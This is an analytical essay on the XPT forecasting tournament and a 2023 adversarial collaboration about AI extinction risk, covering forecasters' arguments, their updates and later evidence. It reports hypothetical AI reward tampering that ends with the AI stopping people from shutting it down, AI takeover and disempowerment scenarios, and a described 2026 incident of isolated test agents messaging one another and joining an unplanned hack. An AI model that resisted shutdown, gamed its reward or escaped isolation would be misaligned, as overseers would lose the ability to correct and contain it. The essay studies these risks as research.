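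The same survey gives medians for AGI by 2070 of 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. Multiplying each group's two numbers gives the part of its extinction risk that comes from AGI before 2070:

superforecasters: 0.13 × 1% = 0.13%

AI experts: 0.20 × 6% = 1.2%

The superforecasters' 0.13% would become 0.20% if they adopted the experts' timing but kept their own view of the danger, and 0.78% if they adopted the experts' view of the danger but kept their own timing. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AGI would do, and much less about when it will arrive. This calculation is rough because medians do not necessarily multiply neatly, the survey paid nobody for accuracy, and some people may have answered after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 had changed their minds about timing.

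### Means and motives

Hadshar's second category covers arguments about how AGI, once it exists, could kill more than a tenth of humanity, or nearly everyone. Team 338 wrote that "it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone", and other teams gave reasons. Team 339 thought that even a superintelligent AI bent on killing would need vast resources to track people down. Team 344 pointed to the two million inhabitants of the Sahara and to roughly ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes, twice the number that would have to survive for the question to resolve as "no". Team 343 compared such people to raccoons, which humans don't try to exterminate because they pose little threat. It argued that an AI would have as little reason to hunt down villagers in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. Team 336 expected the armed forces of several countries to fight back while the AI was still trying to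 gain control of mines and chip supplies.

Other members suggested possible weapons, including self-replicating nanobots (team 341), an engineered pathogen (team 336), and control of the supply chains on which people depend (team 337). Team 341 imagined a military computer virus that passes a test of its ability to launch nuclear weapons, then decides to demonstrate that ability for real on 1 May, using the holiday parades as cover. The most general reply to the point about logistics came from team 338, which argued that an AGI would develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. That may well be true, but the same reply could be made to any objection about practical difficulty. The sceptics have a similar problem, because they judge the difficulty by what human armies and governments could do.

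Hadshar's third category is incentives, since an AI with the means to cause harm may have no reason to use them. Team 337 suggested that superior AIs might regard people as ants, a nuisance at worst. If AIs did take an interest in human affairs, the team thought, they would probably want "to control and not destroy", since people could be useful. The team also asked why an AI would fight over Earth when space has far more resources.

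Team 341 gave one of the few step-by-step arguments in the collection. An AI trained to maximise a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to reprogram it or shut it down. The AI would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by stopping them first. Team 338 described an AI that kills people as a side effect of removing oxygen from the atmosphere to prevent metal from corroding. Team 342 worried about rival AGIs that fight each other and wipe out humans as bystanders.

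None of these arguments requires the AI to have ill intent, so replying that it won't have any does not rebut them. Team 341's argument depends on the AI caring about the reward itself and planning far enough ahead to defend it, but the quoted text gives no reason to expect either. A sceptic could reject those assumptions while accepting every later step.

### Speed, safety and control

In the category of sudden emergence, Hadshar lists only arguments that it could happen. Team 336 described an AI of roughly human ability that repeatedly redesigns itself until it is superintelligent. Team 338 guessed that AI would be able to speed up its own development after 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or equally large improvements in algorithms. That range runs from a hundred thousand to a quadrillion times as much computing power, which is too wide to predict much. Team 343 noted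 that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic although nobody had programmed it to. A sudden jump matters because it would leave people little time to notice a problem and fix it.

Some forecasters in the tournament may still have argued for gradual progress. Hadshar placed the S-shaped curve and the need for new breakthroughs under timing, but they would fit here too.

The misalignment category covers AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. Team 339 expected the popularity of AI safety as a research field to lead to breakthroughs, and thought that forecasters tend to underrate defence in uncertain situations. Team 337 thought that some AIs could keep others in check. Team 344, by contrast, said that safety research was not keeping up with progress in capabilities. It cited the 2022 round of a tournament on the forecasting site Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated progress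 on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team admitted that this was a single data point. Some teams blamed people more than AI systems, because companies want to make money from AI (team 341) and the public may ignore a danger that sounds strange (team 337).

Nearly all of these arguments are about whether people will put enough effort into safety. They contain very little about how hard the technical problem is, even though its difficulty determines how much effort would be enough.

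The last category covers whether humans would hand power to AI. "A human will always be kept in the loop to safeguard runaway AI", wrote team 338. Team 344 argued that nobody has reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, because nuclear war involves delays that make an AI's quick decisions useless. But team 338's rationale also contains the opposite claim, that armed forces will bring AI into the decision because they want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. Somebody who knew how nuclear command works could have helped to settle this. Team 339 expected people to give up control gradually, for efficiency and convenience. Team 337 reported that its optimists expected regulation if AI became a risk and that its pessimists did not think regulation was possible. Hadshar quotes no reason for either opinion.

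### One rationale taken apart

Hadshar quotes at length from Team 341's rationale on AI extinction. As an example of coding, the table splits the quoted passages into eight claims and gives the forecast each claim supports, its category from her list, and the kind of support the team offered.

| Claim | Supports | Category | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe this large probably requires AGI, and many experts doubt that current methods will lead there | Lower | Timing | Expert opinion, without names |
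| Attacks such as poisoning the training data will slow AGI down | Lower | Timing | Evidence: researchers have demonstrated such attacks |
| The logistics of killing nearly everyone make it very improbable | Lower | Mechanisms | A base rate, without a figure |
| People will not give AI sole control of nuclear weapons | Lower | Human empowerment | None |
| Countries could pass laws that direct research towards safer aims | Lower | Human empowerment | A scenario, and a hope |
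| AI could improve itself until it can outwit people | Higher | Sudden emergence | A scenario |
| AI could convert Earth's matter into computing power | Higher | Incentives | A scenario |
| AI could see humanity as a threat to its existence | Higher | Incentives | A scenario |

Only the claim about attacks comes with evidence from real AI systems. Researchers have shown that poisoning data can work, but not that it would delay AGI by a year, let alone past 2100.

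The base rate is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The team wrote that extinction is very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", but did not say which past events it was counting. Human extinction has never happened, but nobody would be alive to record it if it had. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that natural dangers are small, but much weaker evidence about AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

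The three claims for a higher forecast are all scenarios. They could still be right, since an unprecedented event can't have a track record. But quality markers reward facts and statistics, so a coder using them would probably score the sceptical half of this rationale higher, partly because of the position each half had to argue.

Even this small table involves some debatable choices. A second coder might file the claim about logistics under incentives, because the difficulty of the killing would give the AI a reason not to attempt it. Another might split the first claim in two, since a person could agree that only AGI is dangerous and still expect AGI within ten years.

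### How much weight the summary can bear

Hadshar read what the teams had written, grouped the main arguments into six categories and put supporting quotations in footnotes. She does not report how many teams or forecasters made each argument, or whether a second person sorted the passages independently. Without a measure of agreement such as kappa, readers cannot know whether someone else would have chosen the same categories. She calls timing and mechanisms the "core" arguments, but gives no count to support this judgment of their importance.

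Counting the teams Hadshar quotes gives a partial measure of how common each argument was. She quotes seven of the nine teams in footnotes about the logistics of killing everyone or the survival of remote populations. She quotes only team 337 for the argument that AI would look for resources in space. These numbers are minimums, since she chose the quotations as illustrations and had no reason to quote every team that made a point. They also count teams rather than people, so an argument that one person made in each of seven teams would look as popular as one that everyone in those teams accepted.

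Anyone counting the quotations also has to watch for repeats. One passage from team 341, about an AI that does its own research to become more intelligent, supports arguments under mechanisms, incentives and sudden emergence. A passage from team 343 is cited as support for the claim that AI could use bioweapons, but most of it explains why this might fail. The team doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design and deploy such a weapon without many laboratory experiments.

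Teams sometimes mislabeled whether an argument supported a higher or lower forecast. Team 343 described an AGI that makes the planet uninhabitable by cooling it to suit its servers, but the original rationale listed this as a reason for a lower forecast of extinction. Hadshar marks it as "incorrectly tagged", and she corrects two passages from team 341 in the same way in her post on timelines. Team 341 may have made these errors because a lower number means faster progress on a question about the date of advanced AI, but slower progress on a question about the probability of AGI by a given date. A program that counted arguments by the teams' own labels would have miscounted all three.

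Some reasons do not appear in the summary. One participant recalled a teammate who believed that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. That belief fits none of Hadshar's six categories, although it would fully explain a forecast close to zero. It is hard to know how many other forecasts rested on beliefs that a team thought too odd or too obvious to write down.

### Surviving without being in charge

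The arguments about logistics and remote populations concern only extinction in the strict sense. If 20,000 people survive in the Sahara and the Amazon, the answer to the tournament's extinction question is "no", even if everyone else is dead and AI systems run the planet. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more broadly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could happen with billions of people still alive, if they had permanently lost control over their future.

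Some of the reasons given for a low extinction forecast describe humans losing control to AI. Team 337 described AIs that would control people and keep them as a resource. Team 343 compared humans to raccoons, which survive because they are no threat to whoever is in charge. A person could find both arguments convincing, give extinction a 0.1% chance, and still think that AI is quite likely to take over.

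A reader of Hadshar's post asked in the comments what the forecasters would have said about permanent disempowerment. Someone replied with a guess that the organisers had asked about deaths because they are easier to define. That is a reasonable choice for a tournament, but it means that the superforecasters' 0.38% is not their estimate of the chance that humanity loses control to AI.

The forecasts suggest how much the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people matters. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives roughly the chance of extinction if a catastrophe happens, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. Both groups thought that a catastrophe would probably leave survivors, and they differed only a little on this. The sixfold gap in their forecasts of catastrophe is harder to explain by this difficulty, because killing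 a tenth of humanity does not require reaching the most isolated people.

### What has happened since 2022

Some of the premises can now be checked against events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the results of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by then. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

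| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but this is correct only if the outcomes are independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

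Spending shows a similar pattern. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with figures from the research group Epoch. Superforecasters put the cost of the largest training run at $35 million, while the experts and Epoch both put it at $60 million. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, compared with Epoch's range of 34% to 91%. Team 341 had argued that the growth of recent years would soon exceed the budgets of even the largest companies. This was a sensible reason not to extend the old trend unchanged, but it offered little support for growth as slow as 6%.

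Across the 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Assuming that technology always moves faster than people expect would have improved forecasts about AI but worsened those about hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Morris had described plans to study which types of argument accompany accurate forecasts, but the 2025 summary compares groups of people, not arguments.

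Later events have also gone against the forecasters who expected AI progress to stall. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 the best models had reached about 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Metaculus forecasts for a strong form of AGI have also moved earlier, though those for a weak form have hardly changed. When the XPT closed, forecasters on the site gave even odds of the weak form by 2028 and the strong form by 2040. In July 2026 the site's list of questions showed August 2028 for the weak form and October 2032 for the strong form.

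Team 336 warned that "the majority of our team might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI", and the evidence so far supports that warning. The claim that AGI needs a new breakthrough is harder to judge, because developers have changed their training methods since 2022 and a sceptic can say that some of the necessary breakthroughs have already happened.

There is less evidence about control, but it isn't reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. This is hard to reconcile with team 338's confidence that a human will "always" be in the loop. But OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week after it ended and moved to contain them,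 much as the forecasters who expected people to defend themselves would have predicted.

No event has yet tested the objections that an AI could not hunt down the last few thousand people, or would not want to. A superforecaster could now give up every argument for late AGI and still hold these objections. In the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster, assuming AGI by 2070, still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

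## Whether the arguments in the tournament changed forecasts

Superforecasters who doubted that an AI could hunt down the last few thousand people had four months to hear from experts who disagreed, but few people on either side changed their minds. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, the tournament's working paper, report "minimal convergence" and ask why months of debate had not brought the two groups together. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

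The organisers had hoped the arguments would change forecasts more than they did. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that they gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. He followed the debates as they happened and found them uneven. Sometimes an expert would cite the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the discussion would make no more progress. At other times someone would point out a fact that another person had overlooked, and that person would agree and revise their forecast. Arguments changed some forecasts, but they had little effect on the gap between experts and superforecasters over AI extinction.

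### Where the groups started and finished

In the interview, Karger also gave the median forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100, both from the private forecasts at the start of the tournament and from its end. The table also includes the medians from the later survey. The last column is the experts' odds divided by the superforecasters' odds.

| When | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
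|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| End of the tournament | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Survey afterwards | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 9.0 |

During the tournament, the gap between the two groups' forecasts fell by half in percentage points but by less than a fifth in log-odds, from 2.54 to 2.09. The percentage-point gap would also have halved if both groups had cut their forecasts in half, with neither moving towards the other's view. The log-odds scale avoids this problem. Karger's own summary was that the groups still differed by a factor of about ten, as they had at the start.

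The superforecasters' median also fell, moving away from the experts' median. The gap therefore narrowed only because the experts lowered their odds by about half. If the experts' arguments had any effect on the typical superforecaster, something else outweighed it.

Karger was reluctant to attribute even the experts' change to persuasion. He said it may have come from the news, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. The change is statistically significant (p < 0.05) only if each person's forecast is independent of the others, and these experts had spent months talking to their teammates. Suppose 30 experts worked in groups of three and the correlation between groupmates' changes was 0.5. The standard correction would divide the sample size by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, leaving the equivalent of 15 independent people.

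The median can also stay the same when individual forecasts change a lot. One superforecaster initially gave a 21.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2030, while the group's final median was 0.0001%. That person could have gone down to 1% or up to 50% without changing the median.

### How strong an argument would have had to be

By the end of the tournament, the median expert's forecast was 3% and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%, so the expert's odds were 8.1 times as high. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.1, which is strong enough to move someone from 50% to 89%. An expert would have needed equally strong evidence in the other direction to move from 3% to 0.38%. If each had moved halfway on the log-odds scale, they would have met at about 1.1%.

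Few of the arguments that the teams recorded could alone move a forecaster to the experts' median. That would take a likelihood ratio of 8.1, which requires evidence that has at most a 12% probability (1/8.1) if humanity survives, because its probability if humanity dies out cannot exceed 100%. For example, a forecaster might think it 60% likely that companies will rush AI to market to make money even if humanity survives. That claim can then multiply her odds of extinction by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and she would need about four independent claims of that strength to reach the experts' median. She probably already knew that companies seek profit, in which case hearing it again should not change her forecast. The sceptics had the same difficulty when they argued that people live in the Sahara, since nearly all the experts presumably knew that already.

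Yet showing people example probabilities, without any argument, can greatly change forecasts of this kind. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%. When it showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again, their median fell by a factor of about 600,000, to one in 30 million. In a follow-up without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number on the list, so many respondents may have been relying more on the examples than on any belief about AI.

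When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts. Both groups would presumably change their answers less, because they have more practice with probabilities or firmer views on the subject. But until someone tries it, part of the eightfold gap could reflect how people choose small numbers rather than different beliefs about AI.

### Confirming evidence and distant feedback

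Karger and colleagues (2025) write that the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence about the distant future. The best-known reason to expect agreement is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. Each person's forecast is evidence of what that person has seen, so the other cannot simply ignore it. The theorem does not strictly apply to the XPT, since nothing suggests that its participants started from the same prior. Still, a careful Bayesian would normally give some weight to a well-informed person who disagrees.

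Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions that would resolve too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. Consistent with this, strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be.

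Both findings also have more ordinary explanations. Someone who thinks that AI will be dangerous once it is powerful, and that this will take decades, will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without any bias. Karger himself pointed out in the interview that the start of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line. People may misjudge others' views because they often guess what strangers think from what their friends think, and a person who worries about AI probably has friends who worry about it. A wrong guess of this kind doesn't show that anyone avoided contrary evidence.

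The explanation also addresses the experts more than the superforecasters. The experts' median halved, while the superforecasters moved slightly further away. The superforecasters faced just as little risk of embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100. This does not refute the explanation, because strong proponents of AI risk need not be typical experts. But the two findings concern only the proponents, and confirmation bias can't account for the whole result unless it also affected the superforecasters.

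Whether forecasters disagree more when feedback is further away depends on how disagreement is measured. The gap between the groups' final median forecasts for AI extinction grows from 0.02 percentage points for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, but the ratio of the odds shrinks from 200 to 8.1. The figure of 200 deserves little weight, because Karger doubts that people can reliably tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

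### Reasons to discount the other side

Two rational people can hear each other's arguments and barely change their forecasts if neither thinks the other's opinion is strong evidence. Suppose a superforecaster believes that people go into AI risk research mainly because they already worry about AI. She might expect 90% of these researchers to be alarmed if the danger is real and 80% if it is not. Their alarm then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which would raise her forecast from 0.38% to 0.43%. An expert can reason the same way about superforecasters, who built their records on short-run geopolitical questions and might be calm about AI whether or not it is dangerous.

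This explains reasonably well why people did not defer to one another, but less well why the arguments failed to persuade them, since a reader can judge an argument without trusting its author.

Some participants had doubts about the experts. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he saw only a small part of the tournament, and the organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

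Selection may have affected both groups. Karger suggested that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He also recalled three superforecasters who declined because they thought the experts were wrong and the questions would be no fun. These absences could make the starting gap in the XPT larger or smaller than the true one, but they don't directly explain why participants changed their forecasts so little.

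Familiarity with the subject may help explain why the arguments did not change the experts' forecasts more. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent over 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many experts must have met the standard objections already, and hearing an objection again should not change a forecast that already accounts for it. This explanation fits the superforecasters less well. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many participants had probably hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably not enough to absorb them.

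A good explanation of the case for worry might have been valuable, but McCluskey admits that he didn't have one ready. Many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. McCluskey had spent so long among people who disagreed with this view that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people held it. It seemed to him that the most general AI systems had gone from covering under 1% of human cognition to about 10% in a decade, but he found no way to support this with solid evidence.

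McCluskey's main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical methods for causal reasoning, and the problem began to look solvable. But he guessed that the person had similar doubts that they never discussed. He would have preferred to drop most of the questions and concentrate on when AGI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

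Reading a forecaster's reasons can also make a person less willing to defer to the forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of AI extinction at 33% before he considered the tournament's results. He lowered it to between 20% and 25% out of respect for the participants' expertise and track records. He didn't go lower mainly because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, seemed bad to him. He might well have moved further if he had seen only the numbers. Alexander is just one reader, though, and has strong views of his own.

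Better evidence of AI progress doesn't seem to have changed the forecasts much either. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their forecasts. Between the summers of 2022 and 2023, the Metaculus estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15%. Metaculus forecasters are a different and changing group, so the comparison shows only that some people who followed the same news became much more worried.

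### Tired participants and missing experts

Several participants blame the format. One recalled that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been participating for months and no longer had to post, as they had in the first team stage. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread, and kept wanting to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Karger also conceded that the structure may not have suited the purpose. Nobody had to spend two hours on a video call, and no moderator looked for pairs who were not converging and helped them find out why.

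Weak engagement with opposing arguments is probably one reason the tournament's forecasts barely converged, but it is unlikely to be the main one. In the institute's smaller 2023 study, AI sceptics and concerned experts spent far longer on one another's arguments and still barely converged.

XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and the organisers later had doubts about this too. In the Delphi method, an older way of combining expert opinion, participants revise their estimates over several rounds without knowing who said what. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison by the AI model Claude of the working paper and the 2025 article, quotes a passage from the article which says that people change their minds more easily when they have not committed themselves in public, and that the XPT's departure from anonymity "may have been a mistake".

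According to a footnote quoted in the same comparison, 111 people completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts. Because half the experts dropped out, even the fall in their median is hard to interpret. For example, if five experts forecast 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two with the highest forecasts leave, the median falls to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind.

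The real data are at least as likely to have the opposite problem, in which old forecasts from experts who left keep the median from changing. The organisers recruited 32 AI experts, and the final extinction median covers 29, so it probably includes the last forecasts of some who had left. Any who quit before meeting the superforecasters could not have responded to their arguments.

Outside reviewers also raised this issue in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), published by The Unjournal, a project that commissions public evaluations of research. According to Claude's comparison, the reviewers were concerned about bias from dropouts, the way the working paper combined forecasts, and a lack of formal statistical inference. They also asked whether displaying earlier forecasts had anchored participants, pulling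 their answers towards the numbers they saw. That would be another reason for participants not to change their forecasts, whatever arguments they read. The comparison also notes that the 2025 article added a discussion of Delphi but no formal analysis of dropouts.

Karger raised the possibility that the participants were arguing about the wrong thing. People who differ tenfold on the probability of extinction might still agree on what to do, for example on whether AI developers should be liable for harm. Some evidence from the XPT supports this, since both groups treated AI as a priority for additional resources.

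### Small updates and skill

Leaving a forecast unchanged is not in itself bad forecasting. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters in IARPA's ACE tournament made frequent, small updates, while the less accurate tended to confirm their first number or to change it rarely and by a lot. A superforecaster who jumped from 0.38% to 3% after reading one rationale would have acted unlike most forecasters with good records.

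The ACE findings apply only partly to this tournament. ACE questions closed within months, and the news regularly gave forecasters reasons to revise, while forecasters in the summer of 2022 received far less new evidence about the year 2100. Atanasov and colleagues also measured updates in percentage points, so a move from 0.38% to 3% counts as small even though it multiplies the odds by about eight.

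A superforecaster who raised her odds by only 10% a week for 17 weeks would have ended with five times the odds she started with. But a good forecaster should not be able to predict that she will keep moving in one direction, because if she expects to be more worried next month, she ought to be more worried now. So the absence of a steady climb towards the experts' number is what one would expect whether a superforecaster found nothing new in their arguments or never read them.

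### Which rationales changed minds

The medians cannot show whether some kinds of rationale changed forecasts more than others. No published study appears to have coded the XPT's rationales by argument or quality and compared those codes with how readers revised their forecasts, so nobody knows, for instance, whether superforecasters were more likely to do so after reading a base rate or a detailed scenario. The closest evidence is the ACE study of tips, in which highly rated tips led to more revisions but not to better ones, though its questions were very different from those about AI extinction.

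The tournament's records could provide only weak evidence of whether the arguments changed forecasts. They can show when a person revised a forecast and what their team had written by then, but the person may not have read it. People also choose what to read, and those who read the most may already be wavering. Finally, participants could see one another's forecasts, so someone might have revised in response to those numbers rather than the arguments.

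In a proper test, participants would first forecast privately. Software would then randomly assign each of them to see another person's forecast, that person's reasons, both or neither, and would record how long the text stayed on the screen. Participants would forecast again immediately and a month later, in case the effect wore off. Comparing those who saw only the forecast with those who saw both would show whether reasons move people closer to the other person's forecast than the number alone does. Alexander's case suggests that reasons might even make people defer less.

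The analysis has to allow for the tendency of unusual forecasts to drift back towards the group's median. Among the readers who receive reasons, this equation does so:

s × (L₂ − L₁) = a + b × s × (M − L₁) + c × F + error

L₁ and L₂ are the reader's log-odds before and after reading, and M is the log-odds of the group's median. The sign s is +1 if the rationale supports a higher forecast and −1 if it supports a lower one. F is 1 if the rationale has the feature of interest, such as a base rate, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b measures the drift towards the median, and c measures how much further readers move in the direction the rationale supports when the feature is present.

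Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% in a group whose median is 3%, and goes down to 12% after reading a sceptical rationale, while similar forecasters who read no rationale go down to 14%. Her odds fell by a factor of 1.8 and theirs by a factor of 1.5, so the rationale accounts for a factor of only 1.2.

Even if the researchers randomly assign whole rationales to readers, the rationales with base rates may also be longer or better written, which could explain a difference in their effect. The researchers could avoid this by editing one rationale into two versions that differ only in whether they include the base rate.

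An experiment testing whether reading rationales changes forecasts would need many participants. An effect that multiplies the odds by 1.2 is about 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the changes in individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, the experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Having each person read several rationales would reduce that number somewhat, but only 111 people finished the XPT.

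## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between AI risk sceptics and concerned experts

The XPT left open whether people would have changed their forecasts if they had spent longer on one another's arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, supported the project with a $150,000 grant. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

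### Eight weeks of argument

Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their rationales. The eleven in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%, and recruited them partly on the advice of Open Philanthropy's staff.

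Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably productive would not count.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone wrote rationales and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median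 concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end, an 8% narrowing of the gap on the log-odds scale.

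Participants also explained why their forecasts changed, and few credited the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. Another went from 65% to 55% after the discussions, but mainly because they now gave more weight to an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone straight away, so they weren't much less worried about AI.

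On a call, one sceptic asked how likely events in the next seven years were to change their forecast. They put the chance at about 50% and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised this meant their forecast was already too low, and multiplied it by ten. They later raised it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Another sceptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher. These notes make it easier to trace how a forecaster reached a number than most polished rationales do, and they suggest that the smallest probabilities were not very firmly held.

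### Turning a reason into a number

A rationale might say that the forecaster would worry more if AI systems began to seek power. To turn this into a crux, the study asked for the probability that a specific event would happen by 2030, and for the forecaster's probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then worked out the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen, since the two cases have to average back to the original forecast:

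P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U|¬C)

U is the catastrophe, C is a "yes" to the crux question, and ¬C is a "no". The value of information is the amount that the forecaster expects to learn from the answer:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U|¬C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D measures how far a forecast moves from p to q. If q is right, D equals the expected improvement in a logarithmic accuracy score from switching to q. The study used base-10 logarithms.

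Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The value of the question to her is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 = 0.0045. Learning from an oracle whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question has about 2% of that value, which made it a good crux by the study's standards.

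This measure reflects a 2022 warning by Karger and colleagues that questions about dramatic but very unlikely events can be of little use. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. But the sceptics thought this so unlikely (about 0.2%) that the question had little value to them. Their low forecasts also limit how much they can expect to learn. Someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

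### The best crux and what it would settle

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants then forecast 37 questions, spending about ten minutes on each of 33 and about an hour on each of the other four. The table shows median answers to six of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not match any one person's answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if no: sceptics | Risk if no: concerned |
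|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1.0% | 25% | 0.10% | 22.8% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.0% | 28% | 0.02% | 16.7% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0.10% | 6% | 0.10% | 32.4% |
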